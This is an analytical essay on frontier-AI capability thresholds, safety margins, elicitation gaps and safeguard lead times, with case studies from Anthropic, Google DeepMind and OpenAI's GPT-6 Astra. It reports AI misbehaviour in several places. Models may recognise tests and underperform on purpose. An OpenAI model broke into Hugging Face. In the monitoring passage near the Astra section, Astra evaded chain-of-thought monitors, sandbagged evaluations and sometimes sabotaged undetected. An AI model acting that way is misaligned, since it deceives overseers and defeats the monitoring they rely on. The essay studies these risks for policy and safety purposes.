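The laboratory result also goes out of date quickly. According to METR's post, the trial cost $1.9 million and a team of four worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice from the models explained part of the poor result. It also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

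Even so, the trial surprised people who study these risks. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the calculation with the invented $100 million cost, this drop would raise the probability at which the industry should act from about 3% to about 5%, so the most thorough study available would hardly have changed the decision.

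### Karnofsky's objection to a single line

Karnofsky concludes from this experience that the original idea of a threshold was mistaken. Anthropic had hoped that a single threshold would both trigger its own safeguards and help persuade governments and other companies to act.

These purposes need different amounts of evidence. To prevent harm, a company has to act when it can no longer show that the risk is low, but to persuade outsiders to accept costly rules, it has to show that the risk is high. Karnofsky expects a long period between those two points, and by his account Anthropic was still in it nine months after activating ASL-3. A threshold at the start of that period will not convince outsiders when a model reaches it, and by the time a model reaches one at the end, the harm may already have happened.

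The problem becomes serious when a company has promised to pause at the threshold. It would then pause alone, unable to convince anyone else to do the same. Karnofsky thinks that outsiders would see this as crying wolf, and that such a heavy consequence also puts pressure on the people who assess the model.

The decision rule supports part of this argument. A needless pause does much more harm than a needless set of classifiers, so a pause requires stronger evidence. If a needless pause does 30 units of harm and a missed crossing does 99, a company should pause only when the probability of a crossing is above 23%. A probability of 20% would justify the classifiers but not the pause. Karnofsky's objection therefore has little force against a precaution such as ASL-3, which Anthropic could take without convincing anyone and which he does not oppose. It has much more force against a policy that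 automatically requires a pause when there is doubt.

### The case for firm precaution

Someone who wants firm commitments can accept everything Karnofsky says about the evidence and still draw the opposite conclusion. A company hardly needs a promise when it knows whether a model is safe or dangerous. A promise is most useful when the tests are ambiguous and every extra week costs money, because a company that decides each case freely under those conditions will probably keep finding reasons to go ahead. If it waits for evidence that would convince its competitors, it will be waiting until something close to a disaster happens.

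A pause might also create some of the agreement that Karnofsky thinks must come first. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would credibly signal that a company takes the risk seriously, and that it could have pushed others to act. Outsiders would find it harder to ignore a company that gives up revenue than one that calls the risk unacceptable in a report and then explains why it is releasing the model anyway.

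Early precautions can also become less disruptive with practice. METR argues that companies should develop safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them, because early use lets companies test the safeguards under attack and reduce false alarms, in which the safeguards block legitimate questions. A company that waits for strong evidence would have to introduce untested safeguards in a hurry, when false alarms are likely to be most common. METR expects these false alarms to matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

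Williams and Freund came to partly agree with Anthropic. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause if competitors did not take similar measures. They decided it was better for the company to be honest about this than to retain a promise it would not carry out.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how competitors would respond to a pause. A pause could prevent a great deal of harm if they also paused, but little if they carried on, in which case even strong evidence might not justify it under the adjusted rule. No leading company has tried a long pause, so both sides are guessing. The case for firm precaution is much stronger for classifiers, monitoring and security, because they prevent some harm whatever competitors do and Anthropic has shown that a company can afford them. A policy could commit to these safeguards at a low stated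 probability. For a pause, it could set a higher probability and also take into account what other companies are doing.

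## How much margin to leave for faulty measurement

A company that acts when a probability reaches a stated level has to estimate that probability from tests, and test scores rarely match a model's ability exactly. If scores tend to be too low, the company should act at a score below the one that would indicate the ability it fears. This gap is its *safety margin*. The company will miss models that have crossed the threshold if the margin is too small and raise false alarms if it is too large, so the right size depends on how inaccurate the tests can be.

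### Why scores and abilities differ

Part of the error is chance. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The true figure could therefore be more than four times the estimate. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and estimated that the resulting error is often a factor of two in either direction.

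A test can also differ from the real task in ways that make the score too high or too low. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a model that always guesses when it is unsure, which raises its score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at helping doctors decide. A model working on a website may score too low because a CAPTCHA blocks it, which has nothing to do with the ability being tested. A tester can clear such obstacles by hand in a few trials, but not in hundreds. Large samples are therefore good for finding a model's average performance, while a few closely supervised trials are better for finding the most it can do.

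Under-elicitation is another source of error, because many small shortfalls in a test can add up to a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an illustration. Suppose a test depends on nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the version of the model. If each choice preserves 95% of the model's performance, 63% remains, and if each preserves 90%, only 39% remains. The calculation treats the choices as independent, although in practice a good choice can make up for a bad one. Readers of published research often can't tell how large the shortfall is. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on.

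A score that is accurate at the time of testing can later understate what a model can do if someone gives it better tools, trains it further or lets it run longer. Models may also recognize tests or underperform on purpose.

More testing of the same kind reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for a missing tool or a technique that nobody has invented yet. Such gaps in elicitation make a model score below its real ability, whereas chance error can also make it score above.

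### How large the elicitation gap is

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much developers can improve a model after its main training. They expressed each improvement in terms of training compute. A technique had a *compute-equivalent gain* of 5 if it raised a model's score as much as training it with five times the compute would have. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. The extra training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

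In one example, a small model wrote 100 answers to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, trained to check answers, chose the best. With this help, the small model outperformed one that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Training the checker took about 0.05% of the compute originally used to train the small model, but answering each question then took about 200 times as much compute as before.

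Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the techniques also helped with only one kind of task. But the techniques were cheap enough that many people could apply them to an existing model, so Davidson and colleagues suggested that protections might have to start below the capability level considered hazardous.

Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their products, so an ordinary test now captures some of those gains. More recent measurements show another large gap from stopping a model too early. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on each task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised these limits on cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling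 in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended this work to other subjects:

| What AISI measured | Tokens per task | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time | 2.5 million to 50 million | from about 2 hours to about 14 hours |
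| The same measure for one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
| Performance on software engineering tests | 1 million to 10 million | up about 25% |
| Performance on mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | up about 22% |
| Performance on health questions | beyond the usual budget | no further gain |

In another study, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% in simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system. The gains showed no sign of leveling off, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get them.

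A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the tasks that a trigger concerns. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

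These results come mostly from cybersecurity, where a model can check its own work by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. AISI expects smaller gains where feedback is missing or slow, which is consistent with the results on health questions. It also notes that METR's results may not show the same continued gains on all software tasks. A company therefore needs a separate estimate for each domain and can't apply the sevenfold gap in the first row of the table to biology.

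A company can at least check whether its token budget was too small by plotting scores against tokens used. METR (2026) did this, counting every unfinished attempt as a failure. For Claude Opus 4.5, run through Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, the score had not clearly leveled off by the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR's tester decided to repeat the measurement with 32 million. A curve that levels off doesn't prove the budget was large enough, because a limit on time or on the number of steps may have stopped the model instead (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

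Much of this gap is cheap to close. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at one of AISI's cybersecurity tasks cost about $10 on average and at most $60, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Irregular suggests finding the budget at which the cost per successful attempt is lowest. That is a sensible way to judge whether an attack would be economical, but testing for a trigger may require a higher budget, because a determined attacker might pay for a rare, expensive success.

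### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set numerical rules for dealing with these errors. They relied on *effective compute*, a measure of growth that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic made three main commitments:

- It would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from better tools and further training.
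- It would aim for a sixfold buffer, so that a test raised the alarm at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger was expected to appear.
- It would count a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost could make it so.

The buffer had to be larger than the fourfold testing interval. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm goes off at 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units and doesn't test again until 396, when the alarm goes off with the model still well below 600. With a threefold buffer, the alarm would go off at 200 units, so a model could pass at 199 and reach 796 before the next test, when it would already be dangerous.

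If a company tests after every *k*-fold increase and has a buffer of *b*, a model can reach *k*/*b* times the dangerous level before the next test, so it stays below that level only if *b* is greater than *k*. The remaining factor, *b*/*k*, has to cover every other error. Anthropic had a buffer of 6 and tested after every 4-fold increase, which left a factor of 1.5.

That left little room for under-elicitation. If testers missed a technique worth a factor of two, a model at 198 units would look like one at 99 and pass. By the next test it would be at 792 units. Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques were worth more than a factor of five on at least some tasks. Anthropic required its testers to use the best techniques they knew, so the factor of 1.5 had to cover only techniques they missed or that someone invented between tests. But even one such technique could have used up that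 margin.

The 1% rule was more generous, because most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied used less than 1% of the original training compute. It would still have missed some, such as further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers, which took about 10%.

Anthropic also had to translate a buffer measured in compute into a pass mark on a test. To see whether a model might copy itself and survive without human help, it planned a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic thought someone could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. Passing half the tasks would trigger the alarm. Anthropic chose this mark to provide a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but checking that it did would require knowing how quickly the pass rate rises with effective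 compute.

If a model reached the test's warning threshold before the next safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious, but only after writing new tests and updating its policy. If the model was close to being dangerous, training would remain paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If Anthropic discovered that it had failed to draw out the full capabilities of a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

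METR reported in August 2024 that OpenAI tested after every doubling of effective compute, while Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's buffer needed to cover more than a twofold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's more than a sixfold increase.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure. It said that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size precisely. It kept the fourfold testing interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to make the tests thorough.

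More general rules took their place. Anthropic required its researchers to put in enough effort to show what a realistic attacker could get from a model. They also had to test versions without safety training, because that training might hide an ability, and to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

Anthropic was right that one number could not fit every case. AISI's later results show a gap of six or seven on one kind of task and none on another, and the gap tends to be larger for newer models. But outsiders could easily question the sixfold buffer by comparing it with the testing interval and with research such as that of Davidson and colleagues. An informal forecast gives them much less to check. Anthropic could have replaced the single number with provisional numbers for each domain, published the reasons, and revised them as measurements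 improved.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind also no longer states a fixed increase in compute after which it must test. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it assesses each new frontier model before the first external release, except for some low-risk releases, and assesses later versions if they may have become substantially more capable. It keeps a buffer by setting *alert thresholds* slightly below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Reaching one is meant to show that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. The threshold can combine test scores with expert opinion and other evidence.

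When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind studies how close the model is to the CCL and prepares a response, which usually includes safeguards. A false alarm at this stage may therefore lead only to some extra testing, so the company can set the threshold low.

Google DeepMind may lower the alert threshold or test more often if progress speeds up and the buffer becomes too small. It may raise the threshold if a model reaches it but closer study shows that the model is far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable. For example, the CCL might correspond to tasks that take a person 160 hours, with the alert threshold set at 40 hours. A model that scores 40 hours but fails every 60-hour task, even with a very large budget and expert help, might justify raising the threshold to 60 hours.

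The danger is that a company will raise the threshold when it has a finished model waiting for release. Several small increases, each with a plausible reason, could use up the whole margin. A company should therefore reduce the margin only when it has reduced the error that the margin covers, for example by testing with more tokens or adding longer tasks. It should also publish the old and new thresholds together.

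In its framework, Google DeepMind expects that for most risks, others may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its own testers do, so it needs cautious tests. AI research is an exception, because the company doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does to speed up that work. It can look at how much its own progress has accelerated, and so can leave less margin for abilities its testers failed to draw out.

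The margin should also be larger if a company plans to publish a model's weights, because the margin then has to cover every improvement anyone might make later. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers should do this elicitation work before release if they will have no control afterward.

### Ruling out a capability

Passing a test shows that a model can do a task, but failing shows only that it didn't do the task under those conditions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on a model's ability. The developer needs an argument as well as a low score to conclude that a model is safely below a trigger.

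METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the best ones, describes one way to make that argument. The company finds easier tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do. It then shows that its model can't do them, even after the effort an attacker with the full weights might make, including further training and the use of the best available tools. A model that fails these tasks very likely lacks the dangerous ability too.

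Anthropic used this method in October 2024. A model would cross its threshold for automated AI research if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic would consider this ruled out as long as the model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached this easier checkpoint, Anthropic would test it for the full ability, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then.

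A company that can't rule out that a model has an ability can act as if the model has it. Anthropic adopted this rule for all its thresholds in 2024, and OpenAI followed the same reasoning with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Under METR's template, the company would either add the safeguards or halt development and deployment until it can. Google DeepMind includes the idea in the definition of one of its lower levels. A model reaches that level if it understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model seriously undermining human control.

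Taken literally, the rule would apply to every model, because no test can exclude every possible improvement. Anthropic's version required only that a model be unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a group with moderate resources. The company therefore had to account for tools that many people already had, but not for unexpected breakthroughs. People could still disagree about what counts as "unlikely", so a stated probability would be clearer.

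Easy tasks are also useful only while models fail them. METR's template recommends setting the first thresholds well below the performance of human experts. On one of its example tests, which covers laboratory protocols, experts scored 79% and OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 73%. A threshold well below 79% could not have ruled out danger for that model, let alone for a current one. Crossing the threshold would not have shown that the model was dangerous either, so the template treats a crossing as a reason to start more thorough tests.

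### A trigger for month-long tasks

Suppose a company fears a model that can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. It estimates that imperfect elicitation could hide a factor of two, and that errors in the score could hide another factor of two. If its tests give a horizon of 40 hours, better elicitation might raise that to 80, and if the score was also too low by half, the true horizon would be 160. The company should therefore act when a model reaches a measured 40 hours:

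160 / (2 × 2) = 40.

Under-elicitation only ever hides ability, so it does not cancel out as chance errors do. If both errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, their combined size would be a factor of about 2.7, and the company could wait until 60 hours. Acting at 40 hours is still cautious, since the two errors may not be at their worst at the same time and the elicitation gap may be smaller than a factor of two. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed crossing.

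Larger errors change the answer a great deal. The table uses METR's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 4.2 times the estimate, and the sevenfold gap that AISI found between small and large token budgets. These figures come from different tests, with success rates of 50% and 80%, so combining them gives only rough results.

| Ability that elicitation may hide | Possible error in the score | Act at a measured horizon of |
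|---|---|---|
| factor of 2 | factor of 2 | 40 hours |
| factor of 2 | factor of 4.2 | 19 hours |
| factor of 7 | factor of 2 | 11 hours |
| factor of 7 | factor of 4.2 | 5 hours |

With the largest measurement errors, the trigger would almost have fired for Claude Opus 4.5. A company with such poor tests would have to put safeguards on models whose estimated ability was only a small fraction of the level it feared. It could avoid many of those false alarms by spending more on its tests.

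The company could also use two thresholds. It might begin with cheap tests that have a low token limit, and set an alert threshold at 11 hours. If a model reached that threshold, the company would only have to run a more careful round of tests, with large budgets and expert help. If those tests reduced the possible elicitation gap to a factor of two, the company could require the safeguards only for models that reached 40 hours in the careful tests.

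Measuring 40 hours would be difficult. None of the tasks that METR counted in March took longer than 30 hours, so an estimate of 40 would have depended on extending a trend beyond the test. The company would need to write longer tasks, find skilled people to time them, and pay for the tokens. These figures cover only measurement error, so the company would also need to add margin if safeguards take time to build.

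### What a ladder should report

For the same model, a ladder should report a best estimate and the range around it. If the measured horizon is 40 hours and imperfect elicitation understates it by up to a factor of two, a reasonable middle estimate is about 57 hours. The range would run from 20 hours, if the score was twice too high and elicitation was perfect, to 160 hours, about a month of work. A company worried about harm has good reason to act on the upper figure. A panel that recorded the model as capable of month-long work would be reporting the top of the range as the most likely value.

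The mistake would also distort the history of AI progress. AISI earlier estimated that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a ladder that multiplied every measured score by four would record 160-hour ability about seven months too early. If the ladder's maintainers later found a better way to elicit ability and cut the multiplier to two, the next model could appear less capable than the one before it.

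Even an estimate with no margin added should be reported with its test conditions. AISI found that the trend in horizons for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting a model's ability at a range of budgets and comparing model generations under the same conditions. A ladder could use one stated budget for its headline figure and include the full curve, so readers can see whether the score was still rising at the largest budget tested.

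METR's template has companies publish two scores. The first is low enough that the company can be confident any model scoring below it lacks the dangerous ability. The second is the company's best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. The gap between them is the company's margin, which outsiders can then see and challenge.

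## How early a trigger must fire for safeguards to be ready

The 40-hour threshold for month-long tasks allows only for faulty measurement. It needs to be lower to allow for *lead time* as well, which is the time a company needs to test a model, agree on the result and install safeguards. This usually takes weeks or months, and developers keep training better models in the meantime.

### Turning months into capability

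Suppose the company needs ten months:

- up to three months until the next scheduled test;
- one month to run the test and analyze the results;
- one month to decide what to do;
- five months to build the safeguards and check that they work.

If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, ten months is 2.5 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about 5.7. The threshold falls from 40 hours to about 7. In general,

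threshold = *F* / (*m* × 2^(*T*/*d*)),

where *F* is the feared ability, *m* is the allowance for faulty measurement, *T* is the lead time and *d* is the doubling time. In this example, *F* is 160 hours and *m* is 4.

If the company waited until tests showed a model could do 40-hour tasks, its best model might, in the worst case, already be able to do 160-hour tasks. By the time the safeguards were ready ten months later, the newest models in that case would be able to do tasks of about 900 hours, which is more than five months of full-time work.

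All the inputs are assumptions, but outsiders can check some of them. One month for testing and analysis is plausible for a single measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measuring one model usually takes at least one to two weeks. About 1,000 test runs could in theory finish in a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and staff have to check whether the model cheated.

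The doubling time is probably a little shorter than four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts it at about 3.6 months. At that rate, ten months contains 2.8 doublings, and the threshold falls to just under 6 hours. Older estimates give higher thresholds. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days over its whole record, which would put the threshold at about 14 hours, and 130.8 days since 2023, which would put it at about 8 hours.

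The measured trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the threshold between 4.7 and 6.9 hours. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible error changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

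But a company needs to know how fast models will improve during the next ten months, and a past trend can't guarantee that. If AI speeds up AI research and the doubling time falls from four months to two, there will be five doublings in ten months, and the threshold drops to 75 minutes.

At 7 hours, the company only needs to start building its safeguards. It can keep 40 hours as the point at which they must be running. A false alarm at 7 hours leads to some unnecessary engineering work, but the company can reuse much of it, and customers notice nothing. The lower threshold is also easier to measure, since METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026.

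The company can also shorten the lead time. If it tests every month and starts building safeguards while its staff are still analyzing and deciding, it needs six months instead of ten, and the threshold rises to 14 hours. Under a similar rule in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has.

A company that runs out of time can still pause improvements to its own models while it catches up on safeguards, although it can't stop anyone else's models from improving. OpenAI did some of both with GPT-6 Astra.

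### What OpenAI had ready for Astra

OpenAI set its Critical threshold in cybersecurity at the dangerous ability itself, breaking into well-defended systems without human help, rather than at a level models would reach some months earlier. It feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by attacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it did.

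The main events of 2026 came in this order:

- In February, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. It strengthened its safeguards against misuse with each later launch.
- After another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped some research work that could run code or reach the internet. It also paused some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, for two weeks.
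- On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls.
- On August 18, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.
- On August 28, it restarted that run under new security requirements.
- On September 1, it concluded that Astra was Critical.
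- On September 3, it released the model.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

Only 27 days passed between the August finding and the release, but OpenAI didn't build all of Astra's safeguards in that time. The table groups them by when they appeared, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its September 1 announcement and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

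| Purpose | Before the Hugging Face incident | After the incident | Once Astra might be Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop customers misusing the model | trained refusals, classifiers, later checks for abuse | existing safeguards continued | stronger refusals, and stricter limits for high-risk accounts |
| Catch harmful actions by the model | monitoring of internal coding agents and the work OpenAI considered riskiest | monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for GPT-5.6 Sol and more capable models | monitoring of every use of Astra with tools, including by customers after release |
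| Contain the model during research | weaker isolation | stronger barriers around code and networks | the strictest controls for all Astra work, and encryption of saved copies |
| Check the model before staff use it | no required alignment test of this kind | no change described | a required alignment test, then a period of restricted use |

The dates of some misuse safeguards are uncertain. OpenAI presented the stronger refusals as new for Astra, but didn't say when it started work on them. With them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

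OpenAI had about six months to develop protection against misuse, from the first High model in February to the August finding. The High threshold served as an early warning for the Critical one, and the trigger fired in time to protect the release. OpenAI had much less time to develop safeguards for internal work, even though the framework requires them during development of a Critical model. The trigger fired too late to protect all of that development, and OpenAI had to stop work already under way because it did not meet the new standard.

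Some of the protection that the research lacked was already in place on OpenAI's public products. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Extending a working safeguard is much quicker than inventing one, which helps explain how OpenAI could do so much in a few weeks. Even so, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

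OpenAI could have written the Critical security standards before August, while no model needed them, as anticipated in its framework. On August 18, eleven days after the finding, it was still describing changes to the framework as future work. Writing a standard early costs little compared with leaving a large training run idle while engineers work out what the standard should be.

The pause still made up for some of the missing lead time, partly because OpenAI controlled the model and could stop the jobs. It would not have helped against a thief who already had a copy, or against a competitor with an equally capable model. It also depended on OpenAI being willing to delay a major product.

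### Safeguards that take weeks and safeguards that take years

Each safeguard needs its own lead time, because a company may extend its monitoring in weeks but need years to rebuild its data centers. The following table shows when work on each safeguard has to start if it must be running by the 40-hour threshold.

| Total lead time | Start at, if ability doubles every 4 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
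|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 34 hours | 33 hours | 28 hours |
| 3 months | 24 hours | 22 hours | 14 hours |
| 10 months | 7 hours | 6 hours | 75 minutes |
| 2 years | 38 minutes | 24 minutes | 35 seconds |

The starting point hardly depends on the speed of progress for safeguards that take a month to prepare, but for those that take two years it is too low to be of much use. Claude Opus 4.5, with a measured horizon of almost five hours in January, was already far past it. If safeguards took five years and the horizon doubled every four months, work would have to start when AI could do tasks that take a person about four seconds.

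RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. RAND judged that no developer could achieve it at the time and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A company can't get that help on demand when a test score crosses a threshold, because governments have to agree to provide it, and new hardware and buildings may be needed first.

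Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate AI research. This may include isolating the weights, strengthening data center security and reducing the ways an attacker could get in. The company wants the whole industry to adopt this level, which adds the time needed to reach agreement. But its framework lets it wait until a model reaches the relevant capability level before choosing specific safeguards, because it can't always predict what will be appropriate. That is reasonable for filters and monitoring, which staff can adjust quickly, but the company would need to make many of the decisions about a data center years earlier.

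Safeguards can also become less effective while a company is using them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning, but Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

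These were artificial tests, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules. Still, the company concluded that it needs ways to check a model's aims without relying on its reasoning. Nobody can schedule a research breakthrough the way they can schedule an extension of existing monitoring, so research on a replacement has to start while the current monitors still work.

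A company should therefore start long projects on a set date or fund them from a standing budget, instead of waiting for a trigger. It could begin work on SL4 or SL5 now, and use capability thresholds to decide when to stop developing more capable models if that work isn't finished. Some of the spending might prove unnecessary, but the company would not have to rely on a test of 38-minute tasks to predict what models will do two years later.

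### Leading and lagging signs of automated AI research

Lead time is hardest to estimate when the danger is that AI will speed up AI research. If that happens, AI will advance more than a company expected during the months it planned to spend on safeguards. Developers can watch for this with a *leading indicator*, which changes before the speedup begins, such as a test result showing that a model can do a researcher's job. They can also use a *lagging indicator*, which measures the speedup after it has begun, such as a year of unusually fast progress.

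The three main developers use both. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out their triggers in their frameworks, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the trigger in Anthropic's July policy.

| Developer | What fires the trigger | Type of indicator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | leading |
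| OpenAI, Critical | an AI research scientist that is better than humans | leading |
| OpenAI, Critical (alternative) | a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months | lagging |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | lagging |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | leading |
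| Anthropic | progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, or Anthropic expects it to be, and AI is a plausible cause | lagging if observed, leading if expected |

OpenAI explicitly intends its High level to provide lead time. A Critical model will require large investments in safety research and security, so OpenAI wants significant progress on both by the time a model reaches High.

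#### OpenAI's fivefold test

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level comes too late, because the most dangerous acceleration may already have begun by the time a model can do research better than any human. The alternative test triggers even later, because fast progress must first continue for "several months".

If "several" means six, the company makes 6 × 5 = 30 months of normal progress during the wait. OpenAI's own example gives the same result. At four weeks per generation of models, between six and seven generations would arrive in half a year, which would have taken about 30 months at the 2024 pace.

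The critique puts the figure at roughly three years, which is a little high for a sudden jump to five times the normal speed. A gradual rise would make the problem worse, because a steady climb from normal speed to five times normal over six months would add another 18 months of progress, for a total of four years. The exact figure matters less than how many safeguards the company would need before the trigger fired.

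The test is also hard to apply. OpenAI doesn't define a generation of models or say how to compare one release with another, and "several months" could mean three or nine. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only one of the dangers OpenAI tracked for its model GPT-5.5 that had no outside evaluators. Under its proposal, OpenAI would halt when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon has reached two months. That is about how long a good researcher might need to write a paper for a leading AI conference.

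This proposal is much clearer, but nobody could measure it with METR's May tasks, because two months of full-time work is about 320 hours, 20 times the point at which METR considers its results unreliable. It also needs to allow for lead time. If a company needed ten months to prepare and models' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would have to start preparing when they reached about 47 hours.

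#### Anthropic's twofold test in practice

Anthropic's lower factor should give an earlier warning, because six months at twice the normal speed is only a year of normal progress. But Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how long even a doubling can take to recognize.

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that this claim was less certain in the private version. From the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

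METR staff then spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

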